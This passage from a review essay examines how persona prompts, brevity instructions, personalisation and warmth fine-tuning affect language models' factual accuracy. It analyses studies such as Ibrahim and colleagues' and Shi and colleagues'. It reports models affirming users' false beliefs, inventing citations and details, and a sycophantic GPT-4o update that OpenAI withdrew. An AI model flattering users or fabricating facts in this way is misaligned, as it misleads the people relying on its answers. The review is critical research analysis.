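| None | 28.6% | 46.0% | 42.5% | 0.619 | 3.19 |
| RLVR | 34.0% | 49.6% | 46.8% | 0.675 | 3.06 |
| PerMix-RLVR | 41.0% | 48.6% | 47.1% | 0.818 | 3.41 |
| Fine-tuning on solutions rewritten in persona | 24.8% | 41.2% | 37.4% | 0.591 | 3.31 |

Compared with standard RLVR, mixing in personas hardly changed mean accuracy but raised the worst persona's accuracy by 7 points and improved persona consistency. Fine-tuning on solutions that GPT-5-mini had rewritten in persona also improved consistency, but it left the model less accurate than before training.

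The theory explains why the persona would survive, but not why it would become stronger than in the original model. PerMix-RLVR shows a smaller benefit on PersonaGym's separate score for linguistic habits, which covers tone and vocabulary. Standard RLVR lowered that score from 2.44 to 2.13, and PerMix-RLVR only matched the original 2.44. This result is probably more relevant to a developer who mainly cares about how a model sounds.

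The gain in stability was smaller on easy programming problems. The ratio of worst to best accuracy was 0.741 for the original model, 0.721 after standard RLVR and 0.767 after PerMix-RLVR.

The reward also depends only on the final answer, so a model that gets a sum right but invents a story about its schooldays still receives the full reward. Similar training might teach the museum's model to give the correct price, but it wouldn't discourage it from inventing the café.

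### Rewarding style and facts together

Few experiments from 2025 and 2026 reward both style and factual consistency, and those that come close use weak checks on the facts. Gu, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Text Style Transfer for Controllable Intensity*, trained flan-t5-large, a small older model, to rewrite news summaries at four reading levels and reviews at five levels of sentiment. Their reward is a weighted sum of whole-text style (0.5), characteristic vocabulary (0.3) and similarity to the original (0.2).

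The similarity score compares embeddings as BERTScore does, so it may barely change when a number is wrong. In one of Gu and colleagues' examples, a review's advice to order a pitcher of beer becomes "reserve a pitcher of lager" in the college-level version, which changes both the action and the drink.

Gu and colleagues measured content preservation by word overlap with the original. Compared with fine-tuning alone, adding the full reward lowered overlap from 60.5 to 58.3 for reading level and raised it from 45.2 to 47.8 for sentiment. Neither change shows whether the facts stayed intact. The paper also reports a "factual consistency" analysis, but it measures how often a classifier found the requested sentiment.

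In *MOA*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) train role-play models with rewards from GPT-4o, which scores each reply for basic conversation, style and knowledge of the persona. They note that these goals can conflict, because long, structured replies tend to score well on knowledge but sound less like the character. At each step, their method gives the most weight to whichever score is improving fastest relative to its recent trend, and ignores replies that do badly on that score but well on the others.

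With Qwen3-8B, this raised the average PersonaGym score from 4.34 for GRPO to 4.75. Most of the gain came from having the model reason before replying and showing it a stronger model's replies, since these changes alone brought the score to 4.70. Knowledge here means agreement with the persona, which isn't the same as accuracy. In one example, a teenager who loves robotics has to explain neural networks to classmates, and Liao and colleagues count technical detail as a fault.

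Tang and colleagues score the task and style separately. They compare task scores within each group of replies and style scores with the character's past average, then take a weighted sum of the two results. On CharacterBench, a role-play test, their method raised Qwen3-8B's score for keeping the character's attributes from 4.56 to 4.99, but raised fact accuracy only from 2.40 to 2.58. None of their rewards checks whether the facts in a reply are true.

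The paper's results for a smaller model, Llama 3.2 3B, suggest that there can be a trade-off between fact accuracy and character. PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm, gave that model the highest fact accuracy of any training method tested on it, at 2.75, compared with 2.11 for the paper's own method. But PPO also gave the lowest scores for engagement and for sounding human.

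## Does a persona in the prompt change what a model gets right?

Many people begin a prompt with "You are an expert cardiologist" in the hope of getting better answers as well as a different tone. This is reasonable, because cardiologists write more reliably about hearts than most people do, and a model predicting what a cardiologist would write might draw on their writing. But the instruction adds no medical knowledge to the model, and it could lead the model to imitate an expert's habits, such as citing studies, when it has no studies to cite.

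Oh and colleagues tested kindergartener and physics professor personas and showed that a persona can change how many maths problems a model solves. In most of the experiments below, the model also answers from its own knowledge, so the results measure accuracy rather than faithfulness.

### Expert personas on factual questions

In *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023) tested 162 personas on 2,410 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a common test of academic and professional knowledge. The personas included 112 occupations, and most of the others were relationships, such as mother or friend. Open models, the newest from 2024, answered each question with no persona, with a line such as "You are a lawyer", and with a line such as "You are talking to a fireman".

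No persona significantly improved accuracy compared with using none. Most made no significant difference, and some lowered accuracy. Personas that matched the subject of the question did slightly better than the others. Choosing the best persona for each question after seeing the results raised accuracy significantly, but programs that tried to choose in advance often did no better than chance. This would be expected if personas mostly changed answers at random, since a model that answers a question 162 times, once with each persona, will sometimes pick the right option by luck.

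Any change to the prompt could cause some of this variation. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024) tested this in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?* by comparing 162 personas with 30 paraphrases of "a helpful assistant". In all seven models and on all five datasets, results varied more between personas than between paraphrases.

A later study, *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025), asks what a persona ought to do. An expert persona should at least not lower accuracy, and an irrelevant detail, such as a name, should not affect it at all. If M(p, T) is a model's score on task T with persona p, and M(∅, T) is its score without one, the effect of the persona is

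M(p, T) − M(∅, T)

This value should be zero or more for experts. For irrelevant details, the study takes the lowest value among twelve names or six favourite colours, and that should be zero.

The study tested nine open models on 27 tasks in factual knowledge, reasoning and maths. Expert personas helped or made no significant difference on 78% to 100% of the tasks, depending on the model and the type of expert. The irrelevant details were more harmful, with losses of almost 30 percentage points in the worst cases. For Llama 3.1 70B, adding a sentence such as "Your favorite color is green" significantly affected accuracy on 59% of the tasks.

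These figures are for the most harmful name or colour, so they overstate the usual effect. Relevant details had small effects on average. Each step up in the expert's specialisation added 0.8 points, and each step up in education added 0.7. Luz de Araujo and colleagues also told the models to ignore irrelevant details, which helped the largest models but not the smaller ones.

*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) reports a clearer loss in tests of six models, most of them small. Accuracy on MMLU fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with the shortest expert description and 66.3% with the longest. In one example, Mistral 7B was asked for the probability that two dice total at least 3. Without a persona, it correctly answered 35/36. With a maths expert persona, it counted nine outcomes that total less than 3 instead of one.

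Hu and colleagues suggest that a persona shifts the model toward following instructions and away from recalling facts. This would explain why longer descriptions did more harm, and why accuracy fell further in models with more training in following system prompts, but they didn't test it directly.

The same personas improved some open-ended answers. On a ten-point scale, scores rose by 0.65 for extracting information and 0.60 for science and engineering, but fell by 0.65 for coding. A language model gave these scores, and Hu and colleagues attribute the gain in science to a clearer layout rather than new knowledge. Their remedy, PRISM, has a model answer questions with and without a persona and judge which answer is better. It then trains an adapter on the cases where the persona helped, and a gate that turns the adapter off for other questions. PRISM preserved accuracy on multiple-choice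 tests and improved the open-ended answers.

### Where an expert role seems to help

The largest reported gains come from *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Khan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026). It tested 20 models on seven benchmarks with prompts that combined an expert role, such as mathematician, with an instruction to think step by step. Accuracy rose by up to 44 percentage points, but the results varied widely.

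| Model and test | Question only | Step by step | Expert role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, algebra | 20.9% | 23.2% | 67.3% |
| GPT-4.1, algebra | 80.3% | 67.7% | 82.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B, school maths | 86.2% | 85.2% | 87.4% |
| GPT-4.1, school maths | 86.8% | 87.0% | 85.8% |
| GPT-4.1, science questions | 79.4% | 87.2% | 94.4% |
| Phi-4 14B, science questions | 73.2% | 64.6% | 40.0% |

The 44-point gain in the first row probably isn't mainly a gain in algebra. Gemma's original 20.9% is about what guessing would give on a test with five options per question, yet the same model solved 86% of the school maths problems. Khan and colleagues used a program that looked for the earliest suitable answer in a reply, such as a capital letter from A to E. It could misread a reply that discussed option A before choosing D, so a role that changed the reply's layout could raise the score without improving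 the reasoning. On the school maths problems, which have numerical answers, the role changed these two models' scores by only one or two points.

Studies of medical questions suggest that the role has to suit the task. *The Persona Paradox* (2026) found that personas such as an emergency physician improved performance in emergency scenarios but often lowered accuracy in primary care by about 10 points. A role that encourages a model to look for emergencies may not suit minor complaints. In *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026), asking models to respond as a practising physician gave the lowest accuracy of any prompt style. The worst case was Phi-3 Mini, whose accuracy fell from 48.0% to 26.5% on medical exam questions.

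Expert roles can also make answers more useful without making them more accurate. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o mini answered 1,140 open-ended questions with and without expert roles, and Claude Haiku 4.5 rated the answers out of 5. The most carefully chosen roles raised the score for depth of expertise from 3.64 to 3.92 but lowered clarity from 4.90 to 4.55. Accuracy hardly changed, going from 4.05 to 4.01.

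The roles slightly improved overall ratings for advice questions, such as whether to worry about chest pain, but the plain prompt did better on questions asking for an explanation, such as how interest rates affect inflation. Xiao and colleagues found that answers in an expert role were longer and contained more caveats and technical terms, which can help someone weighing a risk but can also make a simple explanation harder to follow.

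### Recent models on open-ended tasks

Multiple-choice tests can miss an expert persona's made-up citations. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, looked for such errors in eight models, including several from 2026. They took real conversations in which a user had assigned the model a role and made versions of each request with and without the role. A simulated user then continued each conversation to a total of three to five turns.

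A language model checked the replies against a list of points for each task, and a program checked whether they followed explicit instructions, such as a word limit. For six of the eight models, the table shows the change in percentage points when the prompt included the persona.

| Model | Correctness of specialist claims | Avoiding unsupported details | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
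| GPT-5.4 | +4.5 | +0.9 | −20.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −4.6 | −1.0 | −17.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +1.6 | −1.6 | −29.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | +9.1 | −0.7 | −28.9 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | +6.1 | −2.5 | −24.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.5 | −0.8 | −30.1 |

The first column favors personas more than the MMLU results do, since correctness rose in seven of the eight models. However, these scores come from a language model judge, which may be more likely to accept a claim that sounds expert.

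Unsupported details include citations, statistics and quotations that have no basis in the conversation. For example, a model asked to write a hospital guideline for heart failure gave more expert advice with the cardiologist persona but added a fabricated reference. Ji and colleagues present such additions as one of the main drawbacks of personas, but the average effect they found was small. The score fell by at most 2.5 points, and it rose slightly in two models. They also didn't check details against outside sources, so a true statistic without support would count against a reply as much as an invented one.

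The large and consistent loss was in following instructions, which in this test concerned things like format, length and required words rather than facts. A museum that tells its model to answer only from a leaflet also relies on it following an instruction, so it would be worth testing whether a persona makes the model less likely to follow that one too.

### What happens when the prompt asks for a short answer?

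A model told to be brief will leave out some facts. It can also say something false when the question contains a mistake. Suppose a user asks, "Why did Einstein fail maths at school?" He didn't, so a good answer has to reject the premise and perhaps explain where the story came from. "He found it boring" is shorter and sounds like an answer, but it implies that he failed.

*Phare* (2025), a benchmark from the AI testing company Giskard, measures whether models present false content as true, how the prompt's wording affects this, and whether models can refute false claims. *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers*, Giskard's analysis of the results, compares a neutral instruction with one that asks for concise answers and concludes that simple changes to the instructions can dramatically affect how often models hallucinate.

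The news site DIGIT reports Giskard's finding that models under pressure to be concise "consistently prioritise brevity over accuracy". DIGIT notes that the company can only speculate about the reason, but Giskard's explanation is that such a model must either invent a short answer or seem unhelpful by rejecting the question.

On ordinary questions, omission may be the more common problem. *BenchOverflow* (2026), a study of prompts that provoke very long replies, tested a reminder to be concise. The reminder lowered the share of fully correct answers, but in several models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, most of the answers that were no longer fully correct were still partly correct. The models seemed to drop supporting details while keeping the main point.

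Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, reports the opposite effect on accuracy. Hakim tested 31 models on 1,485 problems and found 115 on which small models did better than large ones. Four of the larger models then answered those 115 again under a strict word limit, such as 50 words for maths. Their accuracy rose 26.3 points, from 40.2% to about 66.5%. Hakim argues that large models often make mistakes because their answers are too long.

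Hakim's choice of problems exaggerates the benefit. Large models had tended to get these problems wrong with the standard prompt, so almost any new prompt had more room to improve their answers than to harm them. Hakim didn't test the word limit on the other 1,370 problems. The limit also didn't narrow the gap between large and small models on BoolQ, which was the closest of the five tests to answering from a source because its answers have to come from a supplied passage.

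Still, the results are compatible with Giskard's. A maths problem has a short correct answer, so writing less can mean fewer chances to go wrong. But a word limit makes it harder to explain why a question with a false premise can't be answered as asked. Developers who want short replies could explicitly exempt corrections of the user's mistakes, though they would have to test whether their model follows the exemption.

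### Asking for one trait and getting another

Words such as "friendly" and "professional" can also change more than developers intend. To measure how much, Cho, Yuan and colleagues (*Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents*, 2026) reviewed 125 papers on dialogue models and identified 13 style words that researchers often put in prompts, including "friendly", "expert", "polite" and "efficient". They then had eight models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemma 4 31B, reply to everyday messages and requests for help.

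Each model first wrote five neutral replies to a message. Their average length became the target for all later replies, so that a friendly reply wouldn't seem more informative just because it was longer. The model then answered again with an instruction such as "Please be friendly in your response", and also wrote more neutral replies. Another model, GPT-OSS-120B, compared each styled reply with a neutral one and decided which showed a given trait more strongly. If the instruction had no effect on that trait, GPT-OSS-120B would pick the styled reply 50% of the time.

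On average, traits that the prompt hadn't asked for moved 16.6 percentage points away from 50%. Some of these shifts are unsurprising because the 13 words include some with similar meanings, such as "caring" and "empathetic". But similarity between the words explained only about 13% of the variation, and some related traits moved in opposite directions. In everyday conversation, friendly replies from Llama 3.1 8B were judged more professional only 37.6% of the time, over 500 comparisons.

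The effects also depended on which trait the prompt named. Asking for an expert reply to a request for help tended to make the reply seem more curious, but asking for a curious reply made it seem less expert.

Cho and colleagues then tried to reverse one unwanted shift for each model in each kind of conversation. The simplest remedy was an instruction that named both traits, such as "Please be friendly but professional." Activation steering added a vector for the affected trait. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trained the model to imitate replies to the combined instruction, and direct preference optimization (DPO) also trained it to avoid the original, single-trait replies.

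| Remedy | Correction of the affected trait | Change in the requested style | Requested style lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming both traits | +28.5 points | −13.5 points | 12.5% of cases |
| Activation steering | +19.2 points | −21.9 points | 41.7% of cases |
| DPO | +29.8 points | −26.9 points | 58.3% of cases |
| SFT | +26.6 points | −22.1 points | 16.7% of cases |

The last column shows how often the styled reply stopped beating the neutral one on the requested style. Of the remedies, naming both traits caused this least often and used the fewest resources. Its average covers all eight models, while the others cover only the six with open weights, so the comparison isn't exact.

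All of these numbers measure how replies sound to a judge, not whether they are true. When Cho and colleagues looked more closely at Gemma 4 E4B, they found that its friendly replies added reassurance, good wishes and follow-up questions, while the corrected replies contained more direct help and concrete details. This suggests how facts could suffer, since at a fixed length those additions leave less room for them. Cho and colleagues didn't count the facts, so how often this matters is unknown.

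### When the prompt describes the user

Some prompts describe the user instead of giving the model a character. Services such as ChatGPT and Claude can remember earlier conversations and supply parts of them to the model, which is called *personalisation*. This helps when a user who has mentioned a nut allergy asks for a recipe. It could also bias an answer towards topics from those conversations, even when the question has nothing to do with the user.

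*When Personalization Misleads* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) defines a "personalization-induced hallucination" as an error that the model makes with the user's history but not without it. The paper's benchmark, PFQABench, has 1,000 questions for 500 simulated users with long chat histories. Half of the questions need the history, and half are factual questions that take several steps to answer.

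The factual questions are deliberately confusing because the user's past conversations are related to them but can't be used to answer them. For each past conversation, a program retrieved the ten factual questions with the most similar embeddings. It then favoured questions that it had retrieved for several of the same user's conversations or that closely matched one of them.

The researchers tested four ways of personalising three small models from 2024. With personalisation, the models answered only 8.8% to 40.4% of the factual questions correctly. The proposed remedy, Factuality-Preserving Personalized Steering (FPPS), changes the model's activations in three stages:

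1. It finds the layer where the history most affects the probability of the correct answer.
2. A small classifier reads the activations at that layer and estimates p, the probability that the history is doing harm.
3. If p reaches a threshold, FPPS removes the history's effect. Otherwise, it makes a smaller adjustment.

Let h be the activations without the history and h′ the activations with it. Above the threshold, FPPS replaces h′ with h. Below it, FPPS uses

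h′ + γ(p − 0.5)s

The vector s points from activations typical of personal questions to those typical of factual ones, and γ sets the strength of the adjustment. When p is below 0.5, the adjustment therefore makes the model rely more on the history.

These are the results when personalisation worked by retrieving relevant parts of past chats.

| Model | Factual questions | With FPPS | Personal questions | With FPPS |
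|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.8% | 80.4% | 35.6% | 34.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 40.4% | 79.2% | 35.6% | 33.6% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 30.0% | 80.0% | 38.8% | 36.0% |

FPPS restored most of the factual answers but lowered scores on personal questions by one to three points. The experiment probably overstates how much harm a user's history does in practice, though. The prompt instructed the models to answer "based on the relevant chat history", which didn't contain the answers to the factual questions. A model following this instruction might have said that it couldn't find the answer, and the judge would have marked it wrong. The main results also leave out the models' scores without any history, which would show how much personalisation reduced accuracy.

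The classifier's task may also have been too easy. It learned to separate factual questions that were answered wrongly because of the history from personal questions that needed the history. The two groups came from different datasets, so the classifier could score well by recognising the type of question. A harder test would include questions that need both the history and outside facts, such as which vaccines a user should get before a trip they mentioned last month.

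In a second experiment, small models played students and learned facts by questioning a larger model, the teacher. Students with a personalised teacher scored 10.5 points lower on average than those with an ordinary one, and applying FPPS to the personalised teacher recovered 7.0 points. But the ordinary teacher was told to be factual and explain things step by step, while the personalised teacher was told to answer concisely from the chat history. These instructions could have caused much of the difference.

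Better evidence is that factual accuracy fell in all three models as they were given more of the history, which the instruction alone can't easily explain. Sun, Zhan and colleagues don't show how large the effect would be with a more neutral instruction or a newer model.

Personalised models can also be wrong about the user. In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) tested models with 150 user profiles and found that the models made up attributes the evidence didn't support. In a reply based on a user's profile, a made-up attribute is an addition, even if every statement about the outside world is correct.

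### How large is the effect?

Adding a suitable expert persona probably changes a capable model's accuracy by less than five percentage points in either direction on most tasks. Losses of 20 points or more occur mainly in small models and in worst-case comparisons. Nobody has shown a comparable gain that clearly comes from better knowledge.

Instructions about what an answer should contain are probably a greater risk than the character itself. A museum's model told "You are an expert guide" can still give the right price and correct a visitor's mistake. "Answer in five words" or "Answer from this visitor's past chats" can rule out the correct answer. A developer can test each line of the prompt by asking the same questions with and without it, including a few that contain false assumptions.

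## Does training a model to sound warm make it less accurate?

Many developers train a model to be warm instead of asking for warmth in the prompt. The companion services Replika and Character.AI, for example, designed their models for friendship and romance. People who want to seem kind often soften bad news, tell white lies and avoid contradicting each other. A model that learned from their writing could pick up these habits along with the tone.

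Two studies from 2026 tested whether training a model to sound warm makes it less accurate, and their results conflict. In both, the models answered mostly from their own knowledge, so the results are about accuracy rather than faithfulness to a source.

### Five models and 1,617 conversations

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, used 1,617 conversations from ShareGPT, a public collection of chats with ChatGPT. They had GPT-4o rewrite all 3,667 ChatGPT replies to sound like a close, supportive friend, with instructions to preserve the exact meaning and every fact. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten replies: Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral Small, Qwen2.5 32B, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o.

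The researchers checked that the models had become warmer by using GPT-2, a small language model, to estimate how much more likely a reply was after "My friend said" than after "The stranger said". Human raters also found the trained models' replies warmer.

Each model then answered questions in free text, and GPT-4o marked the answers. Errors rose on all four tests:

| Test | Number of questions | Rise in error rate (points) |
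|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions, reworded as if a relative were asking | 500 | 8.6 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 500 | 8.4 |
| Disinformation and conspiracy theories | 125 | 5.4 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 500 | 4.9 |

A statistical analysis that allowed for differences between tests and language models estimated that training for warmth raised error rates by an average of 7.43 percentage points. The original models got 4% to 35% of questions wrong, depending on the test, so the relative increase was large, averaging about 60% over each test's starting error rate.

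In an example from the University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes*, a user asks whether Hitler escaped to Argentina. The original model replied that he killed himself in his Berlin bunker. The warm model invited the user to "dive into this intriguing piece of history together", said that many people believe he escaped, and cited declassified documents in support. In an earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), the warm GPT-4o was asked for the deadliest war that the United States stayed out of. It named World War II, then added that the country had played a significant role in it.

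GPT-4o marked the answers leniently. It was instructed to accept an answer if any part of it agreed with the correct one, so a warm reply that mixed true and false statements could pass. If warm models give such mixed replies more often, the study understates how much accuracy they lose.

### Where does "10 to 30 points" come from?

Ibrahim and colleagues also added a personal remark to each question, such as "I'm feeling down about everything lately", or a mistaken belief, such as "I think the answer is London" after a question about the capital of France. The accuracy gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and 11 points when the user stated a false belief. It shrank to 5.24 points when the user expressed admiration for the model.

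The paper's abstract gives a higher range, 10 to 30 points. This range seems to describe the worse combinations of model and message, because the average on plain questions is below it and the averages for sadness and false beliefs are near its lower end. The 2025 version lists the results for each model separately, and this table shows how many points of accuracy each one lost.

| Model | Plain question | Sad user | False belief | Sad user with false belief |
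|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.3 | 13.0 | 5.2 | 15.1 |
| Mistral Small | 15.1 | 9.2 | 13.4 | 13.9 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 9.7 | 20.8 | 13.2 | 27.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.8 | 11.5 | 4.5 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 2.3 | 6.8 | 6.9 |

Across the five models, accuracy fell by 10 points or more in only about a third of the combinations of model and message type, so "10 to 30" overstates the usual effect. Nearly all of these larger losses involved Mistral Small or Qwen. The largest was 27.5 points.

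The effect of sad messages also varied between models, which the average doesn't show. Qwen and both Llama models lost much more accuracy on sad messages than on plain ones, while Mistral Small and GPT-4o lost less. GPT-4o was the most accurate of the five models before the warmth training.

### Ruling out other causes

Fine-tuning can damage a model's general abilities regardless of the tone it teaches, so Ibrahim and colleagues tested the models on MMLU (a multiple-choice knowledge test) and a set of school maths problems. The warm models did about as well as the originals, except that Llama 8B lost 8.6 points on MMLU. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as before.

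Reply length explained little of the loss of accuracy. Warm replies were shorter, averaging 734 characters compared with 877 for the original ones, and longer replies tended to be slightly more accurate. But controlling for length only reduced the average effect from 7.43 to 6.99 points.

Refusals may have slightly affected the medical results, because the researchers left out replies in which a model declined to answer. According to the 2025 version, the original Llama 70B declined 633 of 14,000 medical questions and the warm one only 50. If the original tended to decline the hardest questions, the warm model faced a harder set. But even if the warm model got all the extra questions wrong, they would add at most about four points to its error rate on that test. Refusals also can't explain the losses in GPT-4o and Qwen, which both declined less than half a percent of the medical questions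 before and after training.

The most important check was to train models on cold replies. GPT-4o rewrote the same conversations in a direct, concise and unemotional style, and the researchers fine-tuned Qwen 32B, Llama 70B and GPT-4o on the results. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than those of the original models. The 2025 version of the paper reports cold results for Qwen and Llama 70B. Qwen's accuracy changed by little more than a point under any condition, and Llama's improved by 4 to 8 points.

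The cold training also helps address the concern that the warm rewriting itself may have changed some facts. Ibrahim and colleagues checked only 50 of the warm replies against the originals by hand. Even if all 50 were perfect, as many as 6% of the rest could plausibly contain an error, which would be about 200 replies. But according to the 2025 version, they made the cold replies by stripping the warmth from the warm ones. Facts that GPT-4o distorted or left out in the first rewriting would mostly still be wrong or missing in the second, yet the cold models did well.

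The University of Oxford concludes that "warmth itself is the cause". The paper is more cautious and acknowledges that the warm and cold replies may differ in other ways. For example, the cold replies were also direct, and training a model to be direct might make it more accurate. GPT-4o's cold training also used a lower learning rate, so that model may have changed less.

### From agreeing to being wrong

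Sycophancy is one way a warm tone could lead to false answers. Each model answered every question both with and without a false belief stated by the user, so a change from a right answer to a wrong one would normally be due to the belief. Warm models were about 40% more likely than the originals to affirm a false belief. But they also made more errors when the user expressed no belief, so sycophancy can't be the whole explanation.

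OpenAI had this problem with GPT-4o in 2025 and withdrew the update that had made the model sycophantic. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) cites the company's account as an example of training that gave too much weight to short-term signals of what users preferred.

They also show mathematically how such training can make sycophancy more common. Their analysis uses the same idealised formula as Oh and colleagues' work on personas. In this formula, training multiplies each reply's probability by e^(reward/β), then rescales the probabilities so they sum to 1.

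Suppose a user states a false belief and the original model agrees 20% of the time. Raters like agreement, so agreeing earns a reward of 1 and correcting the user earns 0.5. If β is 0.5, the weights are e² (about 7.4) and e¹ (about 2.7). The new probability of agreeing is

(0.2 × 7.4) / (0.2 × 7.4 + 0.8 × 2.7) ≈ 0.41

A modest preference among raters has doubled the rate of agreement. If the original model had agreed only 1% of the time, the same training would have raised the rate to less than 3%. A model that is already confident of the right answer is therefore harder to corrupt this way.

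Ibrahim and colleagues used no ratings in their warmth training, so this process can't have made their models more sycophantic at that stage. They suggest instead that fine-tuning amplifies patterns the models had already learned, either from human conversations in which warmth and honesty conflict or from earlier training on human ratings.

### What if the tone stays the same?

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* that Ibrahim and colleagues left out a necessary control, a model trained on the same conversations without the change in tone. The ShareGPT conversations are long and varied, while the tests are mostly single factual questions. Training on one kind of text can make a model worse at another, so accuracy might drop whatever the tone of the replies.

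They prepared 15,870 ShareGPT conversations, about ten times as many as Ibrahim and colleagues used, and fine-tuned three models of about 8 billion parameters. They trained one version of each model on ChatGPT's original replies and another on warm rewrites. The table shows how many points each version gained or lost compared with the model before fine-tuning.

| Model | Replies in training data | Misconceptions | Trivia | Medical exam | School maths |
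|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Original | −9 | −2 | −2 | −14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Warm | −9 | −6 | −3 | +2 |
| Qwen3 8B | Original | −9 | −5 | −3 | +1 |
| Qwen3 8B | Warm | −6 | −9 | −4 | −3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | Original | −3 | −14 | −10 | −27 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | Warm | −2 | −5 | −9 | −23 |

Training on the original replies lowered scores by an average of 6.3 points across the three factual tests and all three models, and training on warm replies lowered them by 5.9. Without the results for the original replies, readers could easily have blamed warmth for the warm models' losses.

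The warm versions of Llama and Qwen lost four points more on trivia than the versions trained on the original replies. This could be a small effect of warmth, but with 500 questions it could also be chance. The test also required an exact match with the reference answer, so a correct answer with unusual phrasing could count as an error.

The control isn't perfectly neutral either. ChatGPT wrote the original replies, while the warm replies had also been rewritten, which may have tidied them up or corrected mistakes. Any such improvements could have hidden some of the harm from the warm tone.

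### Choosing the tone to suit the task

Shi and colleagues also built a smaller training set that was closer to the tests. It has 4,803 examples from ten sources, including the training portions of some of the datasets they used for testing. GPT-4o answered every question in a warm tone for one version. For the other, it used a tone that suited the source:

| Tone | Share of examples | Used for |
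|---|---|---|
| Direct | 39.6% | Maths, logic and law |
| Professional | 29.1% | Medicine and safety |
| Warm | 16.7% | Mental health |
| Firm | 14.6% | Resisting sycophancy |

With this data, uniformly warm training lowered scores on the three factual tests by an average of only 0.6 points. Shi and colleagues conclude that most of the earlier loss in accuracy came from the mismatch between ShareGPT and the tests. That is plausible, but training on questions like those in the tests could also have offset a loss caused by warmth. A version of this dataset with a neutral tone throughout would help separate the two explanations, but they didn't make one.

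Uniformly warm training did lower honesty on one test, MASK, which measures whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, for example when a user demands an article proving that the Moon landing was a hoax. Scores fell by 23 points for Llama, 9 for Qwen and 13 for DeepSeek. When the tone was chosen by task, Llama's score fell by 8 points, Qwen's rose by 20 and DeepSeek's fell by 6.

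This comparison is well controlled because both versions used the same questions and the same writer. It suggests that a warm tone can change what a model says even when its knowledge is intact. But the other version also included firm replies that corrected users, which may have taught the models to resist pressure. A model that writes a one-sided article on request might also still answer a sincere question about the Moon landing correctly.

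Choosing the tone by task did little to reduce sycophancy on a separate test of opinions. Llama sided with the user in 96.3% of cases before training and 90.4% afterwards. The questions concerned politics, philosophy and research, where there is often no correct answer, so the test is weak evidence of whether a model will accept a factual mistake.

*Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes another way to separate warmth from compliance. Fine-tuning with personas low in agreeableness made models both warmer and safer, with modest losses on MMLU.

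### Warmth without any training

Prompting a model to be warm avoids the problem of mismatched training data. Shi and colleagues tested eight system prompts on GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B. These are the scores for four of them, including the warm prompt that Ibrahim and colleagues had used.

| Prompt | GPT-4o mini, misconceptions | GPT-4o mini, medical exam | Llama 8B, misconceptions | Llama 8B, medical exam |
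|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 82.0% | 75.6% | 74.3% | 55.0% |
| Ibrahim and colleagues' warm prompt | 80.9% | 73.2% | 57.9% | 42.6% |
| Warm only for emotional topics | 83.3% | 76.2% | 79.5% | 61.8% |
| Accuracy first, warmth second | 85.3% | 76.6% | 79.9% | 58.6% |

With the warm prompt, Llama scored 16 points lower on misconceptions and 12 points lower on the medical exam. Its score on a separate test of medical reasoning halved, from 43.4% to 21.7%. GPT-4o mini's scores fell much less on these tests, but its trivia score dropped from 73.2% to 62.0%. The experiment changed no parameters, so a mismatch in training data can't be the cause. This is some of the best evidence that a warm manner can reduce accuracy, although it comes from a study written in defense of warmth.

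But the prompts differed in more than warmth. The minimal prompt included an instruction to focus on accuracy, while the warm one didn't mention accuracy. The warm prompt also raised Llama's score on school maths from 39.0% to 64.6%, which Shi and colleagues think happened because its detailed instructions helped the model organise its reasoning. The last two prompts in the table include explicit instructions to protect accuracy, and scores with them were at least as high as with the minimal prompt on both tests, so a developer can ask for some warmth without these losses.

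The larger models that Ibrahim and colleagues tested also gave mixed results. In the 2025 version of their paper, the warm prompt lowered Qwen 32B's accuracy by about 4 points on plain questions and 10 points when a sad user stated a false belief. It raised Llama 70B's accuracy by 4 points on plain questions but lowered it by 4 points when a sad user stated a false belief.

### Emotional questions

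Shi and colleagues' benchmark EMOFACT tests whether emotional language changes a model's answer to an otherwise identical question. They added a sad, angry, happy or desperate sentence before or after each of 1,664 questions, producing 13,312 variants. They ran the benchmark on Llama 8B and DeepSeek-R1 8B before and after training on the smaller, task-matched dataset.

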